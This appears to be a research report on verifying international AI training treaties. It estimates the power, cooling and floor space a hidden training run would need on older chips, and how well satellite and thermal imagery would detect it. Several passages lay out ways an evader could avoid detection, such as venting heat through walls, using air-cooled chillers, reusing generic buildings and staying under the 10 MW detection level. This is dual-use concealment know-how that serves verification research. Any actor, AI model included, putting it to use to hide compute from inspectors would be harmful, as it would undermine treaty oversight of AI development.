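At GPT-3's energy use per FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 4,100 MWh. Spread over 100 days, that is 1.7 MW, about as much as 1,500 American homes draw. The run would need about 4,700 V100s.

For larger runs, the energy, power and number of chips rise in proportion to the compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 41,000 MWh, 17 MW and 47,000 chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 4.1 million MWh, 1.7 GW and 4.7 million chips, and draws as much power as 1.5 million homes.

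The table compares these results with those for other clusters, all running for 100 days with a PUE of 1.10. The H100 row uses the 2.6 picojoules per useful operation calculated above, and the 28nm row uses ten times that.

| Cluster | Energy per FLOP, with cooling | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 50% utilization | 2.9 pJ | 0.33 MW | 3.3 MW | 330 MW |
| 12nm, 40% utilization | 7.4 pJ | 0.85 MW | 8.5 MW | 850 MW |
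| 12nm, 20% utilization (GPT-3) | 14.8 pJ | 1.7 MW | 17 MW | 1.7 GW |
| 28nm, 50% utilization | 29 pJ | 3.3 MW | 33 MW | 3.3 GW |

The 28nm row is the least certain. If 28nm chips use 5 to 20 times as much energy as the H100 for the same computation, the smallest run could take from 1.7 to 6.6 MW. A 28nm cluster that used its chips as inefficiently as GPT-3's cluster did would need roughly double the figures in the table.

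Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable for sites above 10 MW. The 10^24 run stays below that level on every chip in the table, and the 10^27 run is far above it on all of them. The 10^25 run could be above or below it, depending on the chip and the quality of the software.

### Which limits these runs would break

The reference runs match the thresholds above which published proposals would ban training outright, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both also from 2025, set it at 10^27 FLOP but would require a license from 10^25 FLOP upward.

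An evader could therefore break the strictest ban with the power supply of a medium-sized factory, but would need the output of a large power station to break the loosest. The thousandfold difference between the bans affects the power needed far more than the choice between 12nm and 28nm chips, which changes it by a factor of about four at similar utilization.

Some of the proposals also set limits that an evader would reach with less power. Scher and colleagues would monitor any run above 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size on V100s would use 41 MWh, or 17 kilowatts for 100 days, about what 15 homes draw. Their draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training (further training of an existing model). At GPT-3's energy use per FLOP, reaching that limit would take 170 kilowatts over 100 days.

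The post-training limit matters because further training can improve a model a great deal. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o1. The two had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. An evader who started from a freely available model would skip pretraining, the part of the work that uses the most power.

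*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20 FLOP/s. If these limits apply to rated speed, 80,000 V100s would reach the lower one and draw about 29 MW. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at full utilization and about 16 years at GPT-3's utilization. A cluster that could finish in 100 days would need nearly 60 times the speed *A Narrow Path* allows. Under that proposal, an inspector would have grounds to act against a 12nm site at about 29 MW, long before it reached the 1.7 GW needed for a 100-day run.

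### What would change the answer

On V100s at GPT-3's utilization, the 10^25 run needs 57 MW to finish in 30 days, 17 MW in 100 days, or 4.7 MW in a year. The 10^27 run needs about 470 MW even over a year.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Companies have a reason to limit the length of a run, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake one that takes too long. A treaty that held everyone else back would weaken that reason. An evader might then accept a run of a year or more, though every extra month would give inspectors and informers more time to expose it.

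**Utilization.** If software keeps the chips twice as busy, the same run needs half as many chips. This cuts power by slightly less than half, because a busy chip draws more than a waiting one. The difference is probably small for the V100, since the chips in the GPT-3 cluster already drew close to their rated power while doing a fifth of their rated work.

**Chip design.** Patterson and colleagues compared the same small training job on two chips that appeared at about the same time. Eight NVIDIA P100s, which are 16nm chips without matrix units, used 316 kilowatt-hours in an average American data center. Eight of Google's TPU v2 chips, which were built for neural networks, used 40 kilowatt-hours in a Google data center. The TPUs did 5.6 times as much work per watt, and Google's more efficient data center accounted for the remaining factor of 1.4.

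Based on the P100 result, an evader using salvaged P100 graphics chips would need about 5.6 MW for the 10^24 run and 5.6 GW for the 10^27 run, assuming a PUE of 1.10. Graphics chips from the 28nm generation would need still more. These estimates are rough, because the result comes from a small job and modern software might get more out of the chips. But they suggest that an evader would gain more from a new chip design than from a newer node.

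**Cooling.** The 10^25 run on V100s would take 17 MW at a PUE of 1.10, which is good. At 1.59, the American average in 2020 according to Patterson and colleagues, it would take 25 MW.

**Experiments.** Developers test many ideas at small scale before committing to a full run. Public figures are scarce, but Patterson and colleagues cite one project whose exploration used about as much computing as its final training. If that held for a 10^25 run, the evader would need 34 MW for 100 days or 17 MW for 200. Some of this work might not need the secret cluster, because the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. However, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

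During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating text, and chips usually reach lower utilization when generating text than when training on it. If half of a run's operations took place at half the usual utilization, and the chips drew the same power throughout, the average energy per FLOP would rise by 50 percent, and the 17 MW site would need 26 MW.

### The largest real runs

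Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half of the largest reference run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each main GPT model used to take roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, but OpenAI made it smaller.

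Anthropic has since revealed that its models take less computing to train than outsiders had assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and some took much less. They included models that were the most capable available at release.

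The word "most" allows for exceptions, and in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, but they are more useful for sizing a cluster than a ceiling that may not apply to the best models.

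The table gives the power each of these runs would need if it lasted 100 days. For 12nm chips, the lower value assumes 40 percent utilization and the higher one GPT-3's 20 percent. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, comes from Scher and colleagues.

| Run | FLOP | H100 | 12nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.3 MW | 3.4–6.8 MW | 13 MW |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | 33 MW | 85–170 MW | 330 MW |
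| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10^26 | 100 MW | 260–510 MW | 1 GW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 170 MW | 430–850 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 500 MW | 1.3–2.6 GW | 5 GW |

The biggest data centers can do much more computing than any of these runs required. Epoch AI puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW for the computers alone. At 50 percent utilization, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 16 days. Companies also use such sites for experiments and for serving customers, so the size of a site is weak evidence of the size of any one training run.

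To match the speed of Colossus 2, an evader would need about 4.9 GW on 12nm chips at 40 percent utilization or 19 GW on 28nm chips at 50 percent, again before cooling. The 28nm figure is more than New York City's peak demand of 11 GW, and more than the combined 15.7 GW that the computers in all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's survey can draw.

### Breaking a limit and matching the frontier

Until a treaty's members change its computing limit, the energy needed to exceed it on a given chip stays the same if software keeps the chip no busier. On that condition, a run of 10^25 FLOP on V100s will take 41,000 MWh in 2030, the same as in 2020. But the resulting model would be more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

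Some of these gains are large. According to Patterson (2023), better model design cut energy use by a factor of four between Google's original Transformer in 2017 and its Primer in 2021. Nesov estimates that methods that became available during 2026 give about a threefold gain. If he is right about that and about Fable 5.0, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26. On 12nm chips at GPT-3's utilization, that would cut the power from about 510 MW to 170 MW.

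Small secret runs may benefit less than these numbers imply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small runs and more in large ones. A gain that a leading company measures at 10^26 FLOP could be smaller at 10^24 FLOP. The evader would also have to learn the methods from publications, steal them, or find them through experiments that themselves use a great deal of computing.

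A cluster built to match the most capable models would have to keep growing, because the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If Grok 4 marks the current level and the trend continues, a 12nm cluster that could match it with 850 MW would need 4.3 GW within a year and 21 GW within two to keep up. Old chips don't become more efficient, so the cluster's power use would have to grow almost as fast as its computing.

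The trend may not continue. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms now account for most of the progress. He still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning take so much of it. If he is right, a country that stole the finished methods could match the frontier with 170 MW or less of 12nm chips, but one that had to discover the methods itself would need far more.

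The user backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, took Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring computing. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities take. Nobody knows how much they take, so Scher and colleagues chose a low limit.

The power needed for a full training run will fall as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that treaty limits will have to fall with it. Domestic laws already face the same pressure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25.

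Lower limits help the evader in one respect, because each tenfold cut in the limit also divides the power needed for the smallest violation by ten. One such cut offsets all the extra power that 28nm chips need compared with H100s. Breaking a limit of 10^25 FLOP with H100s takes 3.3 MW for 100 days, and so does breaking a limit of 10^24 FLOP with 28nm chips.

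## What cooling and power equipment would the site need, and would satellite photographs show it?

Satellite photographs would almost certainly reveal the 1.7 GW site that a 10^27 run needs on 12nm chips, because its cooling equipment would be comparable in scale to that of the world's largest data centers. The 1.7 MW site for a 10^24 run would need only two or three cooling units of a type that hospitals and supermarkets also use, so an analyst would have no reason to examine it closely. The 17 MW site for a 10^25 run is harder to judge. It would probably stand out if the evader built it like a modern AI data center, but older chips also fit in a more ordinary-looking building.

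### How the heat gets outdoors

Data centers cool chips with air or liquid. In air cooling, a block of metal fins sits on the chip, and fans blow room air across it. In liquid cooling, a coolant flows through a metal plate on the chip, carries the heat out of the rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) and passes it to a separate loop of water. Liquid absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air, so modern AI data centers depend on liquid cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell chips draws more than 100 kW, while racks in other data centers commonly draw 10 kW.

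The operator then has to move the heat from the building to the outdoors, and there are four common ways to do it:

- A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator. It moves heat from the indoor water to a second loop, which runs outside to a cooling tower. Fans draw air past the water there, some of it evaporates, and the evaporation cools the rest.
- An air-cooled chiller also refrigerates the indoor water, but its fans blow outdoor air straight over the hot coils. It evaporates no water and uses more electricity.
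- A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans and no refrigeration. It works only while the outdoor air is cooler than the water inside.
- A river, a lake or the sea can take the heat directly. If the water warms by 10°C, a 17 MW site needs a flow of about 0.4 cubic meters a second, and a 1.7 GW site needs about 41, which is the flow of a medium-sized river.

A site cooled by river water would have a pump house and pipes instead of cooling towers. These are harder to recognize from above, but the warm outflow might show in infrared images.

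Mature-node chips can often be cooled with air. A V100 is rated at a quarter of a Blackwell chip's power, and NVIDIA used air to cool its eight-chip V100 server, though Google used liquid for its 450-watt TPU v3. Each V100 in the GPT-3 cluster drew 330 watts, including its share of the server's power, so an ordinary 10 kW rack would hold about 30 of them. With 10 kW racks, the evader would need ten times as many racks per megawatt as a site with 100 kW racks.

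Spreading the chips out takes up more floor space, but it also makes the cooling easier to overlook. Epoch AI explains that AI data centers put cooling equipment outdoors because they produce too much heat in too little space to blow it out through the sides of the building. In a cool climate, a cluster of older chips could blow its heat out that way. The computers at the 17 MW site give off about 15.5 MW of heat. If the air warms by 12°C as it passes through, fans have to move about 1,070 cubic meters a second. At an air speed of 3 meters a second, that requires about 360 square meters of vents for outgoing air and the same area for incoming air. A strip of vents 4 meters high and 90 meters long on each side of a warehouse would be enough, and it would hardly show in a photograph taken from directly overhead.

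Amazon already operates something similar. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group measures data centers from satellite images, describes a standard Amazon Web Services building that has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The 10^25 run needs a similar number of chips, 47,000 V100s. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get denser, but an evader using old chips wouldn't face that problem.

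### Equipment for the three runs

The table gives rough equipment sizes for a site using 12nm chips at GPT-3's energy use per FLOP. The cooling rows are alternatives, because a site would need either chillers or cooling towers to remove most of its heat. Those rows leave out spare units.

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1.7 MW | 17 MW | 1.7 GW |
| Racks at 10 kW each | 155 | 1,550 | 155,000 |
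| Building area | 500–1,700 m² | 5,000–17,000 m² | 0.5–1.7 km² |
| Air-cooled chillers of about 1 MW | 2 | 17 | 1,700 |
| Large cooling towers of 30 MW | – | 1 | 57 |
| Water evaporated per day, with towers | 60 m³ | 600 m³ | 60,000 m³ |
| Grid connection | local power line | one small substation | about 12 large substations |

**Floor space.** The lower estimate allows 3 square meters for each rack and its share of the aisles, and excludes corridors, power rooms and offices. The upper estimate uses the ratio of floor area to power at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which covers 100,000 square meters for 100 MW. The cluster for the smallest run would fit in a supermarket, and the one for the middle run would take up to two and a half soccer fields. A campus also needs land between its buildings. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometers for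 a planned 1.2 GW, and at that ratio the largest run would need about 5 square kilometers.

**Cooling units.** The tower size comes from a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or 30 MW per tower. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's computing at only 79 MW. Google probably installed spare towers and sized them for hot, humid days. With the same margin, the 1.7 GW site would have about 140 towers. A real 17 MW site would probably use several smaller towers rather than one large one, so it could keep running while one was being repaired.

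**Water.** Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.43 million joules, so a site that gets rid of 1.7 GW entirely by evaporation loses about 700 kilograms a second, or 60,000 cubic meters a day. That is a third of the average daily direct water use of all US data centers in 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 17.4 billion gallons for the year. Some heat leaves as warm air, which lowers the figure. Operators also have to drain some water to stop salts from building up. If they let the salts reach four times their original concentration, the drained water equals a third of the amount evaporated. A site of this size would need its own pipeline or reservoir, but an ordinary water main could supply the 60 cubic meters a day needed for the smallest run.

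Air-cooled chillers avoid the water use but need more power. The runs above use a PUE of 1.10, an average from an efficient data center, but the power equipment has to handle the hottest day of the year. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, the middle site would need a supply of 22 MW and the largest 2.2 GW.

**Power equipment.** A substation lowers the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the site can use. In the US it usually looks like a gray slab with metal boxes and cables on it. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, draws power from an older substation that supplies 8 MW and newer ones that supply roughly 150 MW each. The 17 MW site would need a substation about twice the size of the 8 MW one, a size many factories have. The 1.7 MW site could take its power from a local line through one or two transformers.

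Most data centers also have rows of diesel generators for power cuts, and the plans for one of Amazon's sites for Anthropic include 238 of them. An evader could leave them out, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and a power cut would only delay it.

### Which equipment looks unusual

The cooling equipment a site needs depends on how much heat the chips produce, not how much computing they do, so the scale that Koopmanschap and Barten worked out for modern chips also applies to old ones.

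Koopmanschap and Barten expect a 10 MW site to use arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. The data center could fit in about 2,000 square meters, since modern racks are dense. They consider a row of tall towers beside such a small building an anomaly. Of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do.

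Three facts weaken that comparison. The US has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all of them smaller than 18,500 square meters, so 3 percent is still around 170,000 buildings. The survey behind the figures also leaves out factories, many of which have cooling towers. Finally, a cluster of old chips would need a larger building than a cluster of newer chips producing the same heat, so its towers would look less out of proportion to the building.

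At 1 MW, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. The chillers are long boxes with fans on top, standing on a roof or a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them too. Central chillers serve only 3 percent of US commercial buildings but 19 percent of the floor space, so they are mostly on larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless consider a chiller plant unremarkable on a small or mid-size commercial building. The 1.7 MW site for the 10^24 run would have this kind of equipment.

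At 100 kW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container. One model from the equipment maker Vertiv has two to six cooling units between its racks. Its small outdoor condensers resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 percent of US commercial buildings. A site of roughly this size could still break the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

An evader willing to pay a higher electricity bill could cool 17 MW with 17 air-cooled chillers instead of towers. There would be more machines, but each would be less distinctive. Seventeen in a row would still be a lot for a building of 5,000 square meters, though the evader could spread them over several buildings.

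### How analysts measure a known site

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for estimating a data center's power from photographs. Its analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. They then identify the type of cooling, count the cooling units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the units' floor area. The method requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

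Epoch AI built its model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Two formulas then lead to the site's power:

computer power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

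A cooling unit's capacity depends on how its owner runs it, so based on the specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI learned the real cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. At Omaha, the 210.5 MW almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit document. Elsewhere, the estimates were 77 to 118 percent of a reference value, such as one based on the number of chips. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same reference values, so they are not an independent test. Its own further analysis suggests that four out of five estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

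Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size.

Photographs can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips. Satellite cameras often record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves colored smears in the picture. Analysts used these smears, vapor above the cooling towers, and cars outside to judge when each building started running. Crews started clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so an inspector would have had 20 months' notice. An inspector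 would have less notice if the cluster went into an existing building. xAI reportedly set up its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in 122 days.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They think it may be hard even to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling could help. Epoch AI did distinguish AI buildings at the Horinger campus, where only two of the three zones have the cooling capacity that suggests AI work. But this method depends on AI buildings producing unusually concentrated heat, and a building full of 12nm chips in 10 kW racks would look more like the third zone.

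Estimating a site's computing from its power is harder. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from the owner and the date, which would not work for a secret site. At Horinger, 170 MW of power for the computers supports an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW each. At xAI's Colossus 2, the figure is about 0.84 kW. The same cooling towers can therefore serve two and a half times as much computing at one site as at another, and the difference would be greater with 28nm chips. An inspector who found a site would have to go inside to learn how much computing it did.

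### Finding a site nobody has announced

Analysts have had much more success measuring data centers than finding them without leads. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then turns to satellite images. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county on Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They knew which county to search and what design to look for, but someone hiding a data center would try to keep its location secret and avoid a recognizable design. Analysts do sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

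Epoch AI's catalog has grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that it covered 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent of AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing. The 1.7 MW and 17 MW sites are both far below that size, so the catalog's growth is weak evidence of whether anyone would find them.

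Two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also started from known locations. The first concerns the Ajman data center, which the Emirati company Khazna announced on October 15, 2024. A free satellite image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed ground, so the announcement that work had begun was accurate. In April 2025, Khazna wrongly reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. But an image from May 2024, before the announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some storage units, with no sign of what Khazna planned to build.

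The second case study is of Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of 8 MW and one of about 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later figures matched this estimate. The estimate from the cooling equipment had a much wider range, from 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected 300 MW. On-site power plants can also reveal a site, and aerial photographs of Colossus showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

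The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite photographs are better for following the construction of data centers than for finding them. Even very large data centers may have buildings too generic to identify, and smaller ones can occupy existing commercial buildings. Substations may also be out of view, since those in the Emirates are often indoors because of the heat and those in China often have a roof over them.

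Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price, which a government could afford. Examining 9.6 million square kilometers of images would be harder. The Federation of American Scientists regards automatic detection of data centers as mostly conceptual so far, partly because they are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

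In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the two smallest was a university cluster. This test is the main evidence for their view that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW.

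The results fit what is known about cooling equipment, but they do not establish a detection limit at 10 MW. The largest site the program missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample contained nothing between that and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. It could also be above 10 MW if the sites it recognized were all much larger than that.

The numbers are also too small to give reliable detection rates. A program that found half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that missed one large site in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of finding them all. They also don't report a false alarm rate. If a nationwide search wrongly flagged 1 percent of the roughly 170,000 smaller US commercial buildings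 with cooling towers, inspectors would have to check 1,700 buildings that weren't data centers.

A larger sample would fix these problems but not the selection bias. Researchers can only test a program on data centers whose locations are already known, and the owners of those sites made no effort to hide them. Someone trying to hide a data center would choose a different building. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), an ordinary industrial building is easier to use as a disguise than a site underground or underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of undisguised sites. They add that it is not a lower bound on what can be detected, because intelligence agencies may have better images and methods than the public and might find smaller sites with more effort.

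## Would the waste heat show in thermal images from space?

A thermal image would probably show that the 1.7 GW site was running. A sharp enough image could show the same for the 17 MW site, and perhaps for the 1.7 MW one, if inspectors already knew where to point the satellite. Thermal images would be much less useful for finding the two smaller sites, because most of their heat would leave as warm air, which satellites can hardly detect, and their few warm surfaces would look like those of many other industrial buildings.

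### What a thermal sensor measures

Every object gives off radiation, and a warmer object gives off more. At everyday temperatures most of this radiation is infrared, with wavelengths about 20 times longer than visible light. A thermal sensor measures radiance, the strength of the radiation arriving from one patch of ground, and software converts the radiance into a surface temperature. Neither the radiance nor the temperature is a measure of the power used inside a building, because a roof at 25°C could cover a busy data center or an empty warehouse in the sun.

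The long wavelengths of thermal infrared limit the detail in a thermal image. Zhang (2000), in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification*, examines how satellites could help enforce a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. He calculates that a thermal camera needs an aperture 20 times larger than an ordinary camera's to record the same detail from the same height. Landsat, the US government's series of mapping satellites, now has thermal pixels 100 meters wide. The sensor averages the temperature across each pixel, so an object that fills 1 percent of a pixel and is 20°C warmer than the rest raises the reading by only 0.2°C. According to Zhang, the smallest difference the older Landsat-5 could measure was 0.5 to 1°C.

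Sunlight, wind and the roof's emissivity can all change the reading even when nothing changes inside the building. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, estimated their effects for a uranium plant in Ohio. Sunlight could make the roofs another 10 to 15°C warmer than their surroundings, and a steady wind of 6.7 meters a second could cool them by about 15°C. Emissivity is how strongly a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator at the same temperature, and is about 0.9 for gravel and concrete. An unnoticed 5 percent change in emissivity makes the calculated temperature wrong by 2 to 3°C.

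Analysts can avoid some of these errors by comparing a building with its surroundings in the same image. *HeatMat* (2026) used a computer model of urban heat to simulate a district of Detroit, then compared the result with a Landsat image from the same day. The pattern of warm and cool places matched well, but the absolute temperatures differed. The study attributes this to the Landsat image not being corrected for the atmosphere and emissivity.

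Clouds block thermal infrared. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat images of the Ohio plant from 1988 to 1998. He rejected those with more than 20 percent cloud, damaged data or no preview, which left 50, or about five a year. Each Landsat satellite passes over a site every 16 days, and two with thermal sensors are now operating. If the same share of images were rejected, they would provide about three usable ones during a 100-day training run.

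### How much of the heat would reach the sensor

A Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square meters. If the site filled exactly one pixel and all its heat came out evenly through the surface, the 1.7 MW site would give off 170 watts per square meter and the 17 MW site 1,700. At noon on a clear summer day, sunlight delivers around 1,000 watts per square meter, of which a dark roof might absorb 850. The smaller site would add a fifth as much heat as the roof absorbs from the sun, and the larger one twice as much.

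According to Bernstein's equation for heat loss, in still air at 15°C, a surface giving off 170 watts per square meter would be about 11°C warmer than the air, a difference Landsat could easily detect. A surface giving off 1,700 watts per square meter would be about 95°C warmer. No data center has a roof that hot, so nearly all the heat must leave another way.

The roof itself releases little heat because it separates the servers from the outdoors. The roof in Bernstein's model lets through 5 watts per square meter for each degree of difference between its two sides. Its outer surface loses about 15 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air. The surface therefore settles about a quarter of the way from the outdoor temperature to the indoor one:

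roof excess = (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature) ÷ 4

If the air under a data center's roof is at 35°C and the outdoor air is at 15°C, the roof is 5°C warmer than the outdoor air. A roof of 10,000 square meters would then release about 0.75 MW of heat, or 4 percent of the heat from the 17 MW site. Modern insulation can cut the heat flow through the roof to a twentieth of the value in Bernstein's model, which would leave the roof about 0.3°C warmer than the outdoor air.

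The equation does not include the power used inside the building, so two data centers with the same roof and indoor temperature look equally warm from above, even if one draws ten times as much power. A warehouse heated to 20°C on a freezing night would also have a roof excess of 5°C.

Cooling equipment carries the rest of the heat outdoors. At data centers around Phoenix, air-cooled condensers blew out air 8 to 14°C warmer than their surroundings, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). Satellites can hardly detect the warm air itself, because thermal sensors use wavelengths that pass easily through the atmosphere, and a gas emits little radiation at wavelengths it barely absorbs.

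A satellite can still detect the warm coils and fan housings. If each 1 MW chiller covers 30 square meters and is 10°C warmer than its surroundings, the 17 chillers at the middle site would fill 5 percent of a Landsat pixel. They would raise its average temperature by 0.5°C, about the smallest difference Landsat-5 could measure. The two chillers at the smallest site would raise it by 0.06°C, far too little to detect.

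Cooling towers release much of their heat in water vapor, which holds that energy until it condenses, and this may happen well downwind. Droplets in the plume also radiate heat, and Zhang notes that a visible plume is usually at least a few degrees warmer than the surrounding air. Landsat could detect a plume about as large as one of its pixels, but a 17 MW site would have a small plume. If the evader instead blew warm air through vents in the walls, a satellite directly overhead would have even less to measure.

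Ponds are much easier to detect because the warm water spreads out under the open sky. Zhang estimates that a pond needs 2 to 8 square kilometers to shed 1,000 MW of heat. At that ratio, a pond for the 17 MW site would cover 3 to 14 Landsat pixels. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat-5 images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the power station's pond, which indicated that all four reactors had shut down. An evader worried about thermal satellites would have good reason to use air cooling.

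### What happened with uranium plants

The closest precedent for detecting a secret data center by its heat comes from uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope needed for reactors or weapons. A gaseous diffusion plant forces uranium gas through porous barriers. Each barrier has a tiny effect, so the plant needs many stages, each with at least one compressor. According to Zhang, the Portsmouth plant in Ohio used 2,260 MW at full capacity, a third more than the largest reference site. That was about 6 kW per square meter of its three process buildings.

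Zhang and von Hippel (2000) showed in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* that Landsat-5 could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants while they were running, even though its thermal pixels were 120 meters wide. Their *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants are Not Operating* (2000) concludes that satellite images can show whether a large plant is running "in the absence of significant concealment efforts".

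Bernstein then studied Portsmouth in more detail using two of his 50 usable images. The plant's ceilings were at about 60°C, so he expected heat from inside to make the roofs at least 5 to 6°C warmer than the air on a hot summer day and typically 10 to 15°C warmer. The table shows how much warmer the roofs were than the surrounding scene.

| Process building | February 16, 1991 (cold, breezy) | March 12, 1994 (mild, calm) |
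|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8°C | 21.7°C |
| 330 | 11.6°C | 19.7°C |
| 326 | 11.1°C | 17.7°C |

All three buildings stood out clearly in both images. The higher values in 1994 are consistent with Bernstein's estimates for sunlight and wind, although he chose a wind speed for 1991 that made the numbers fit.

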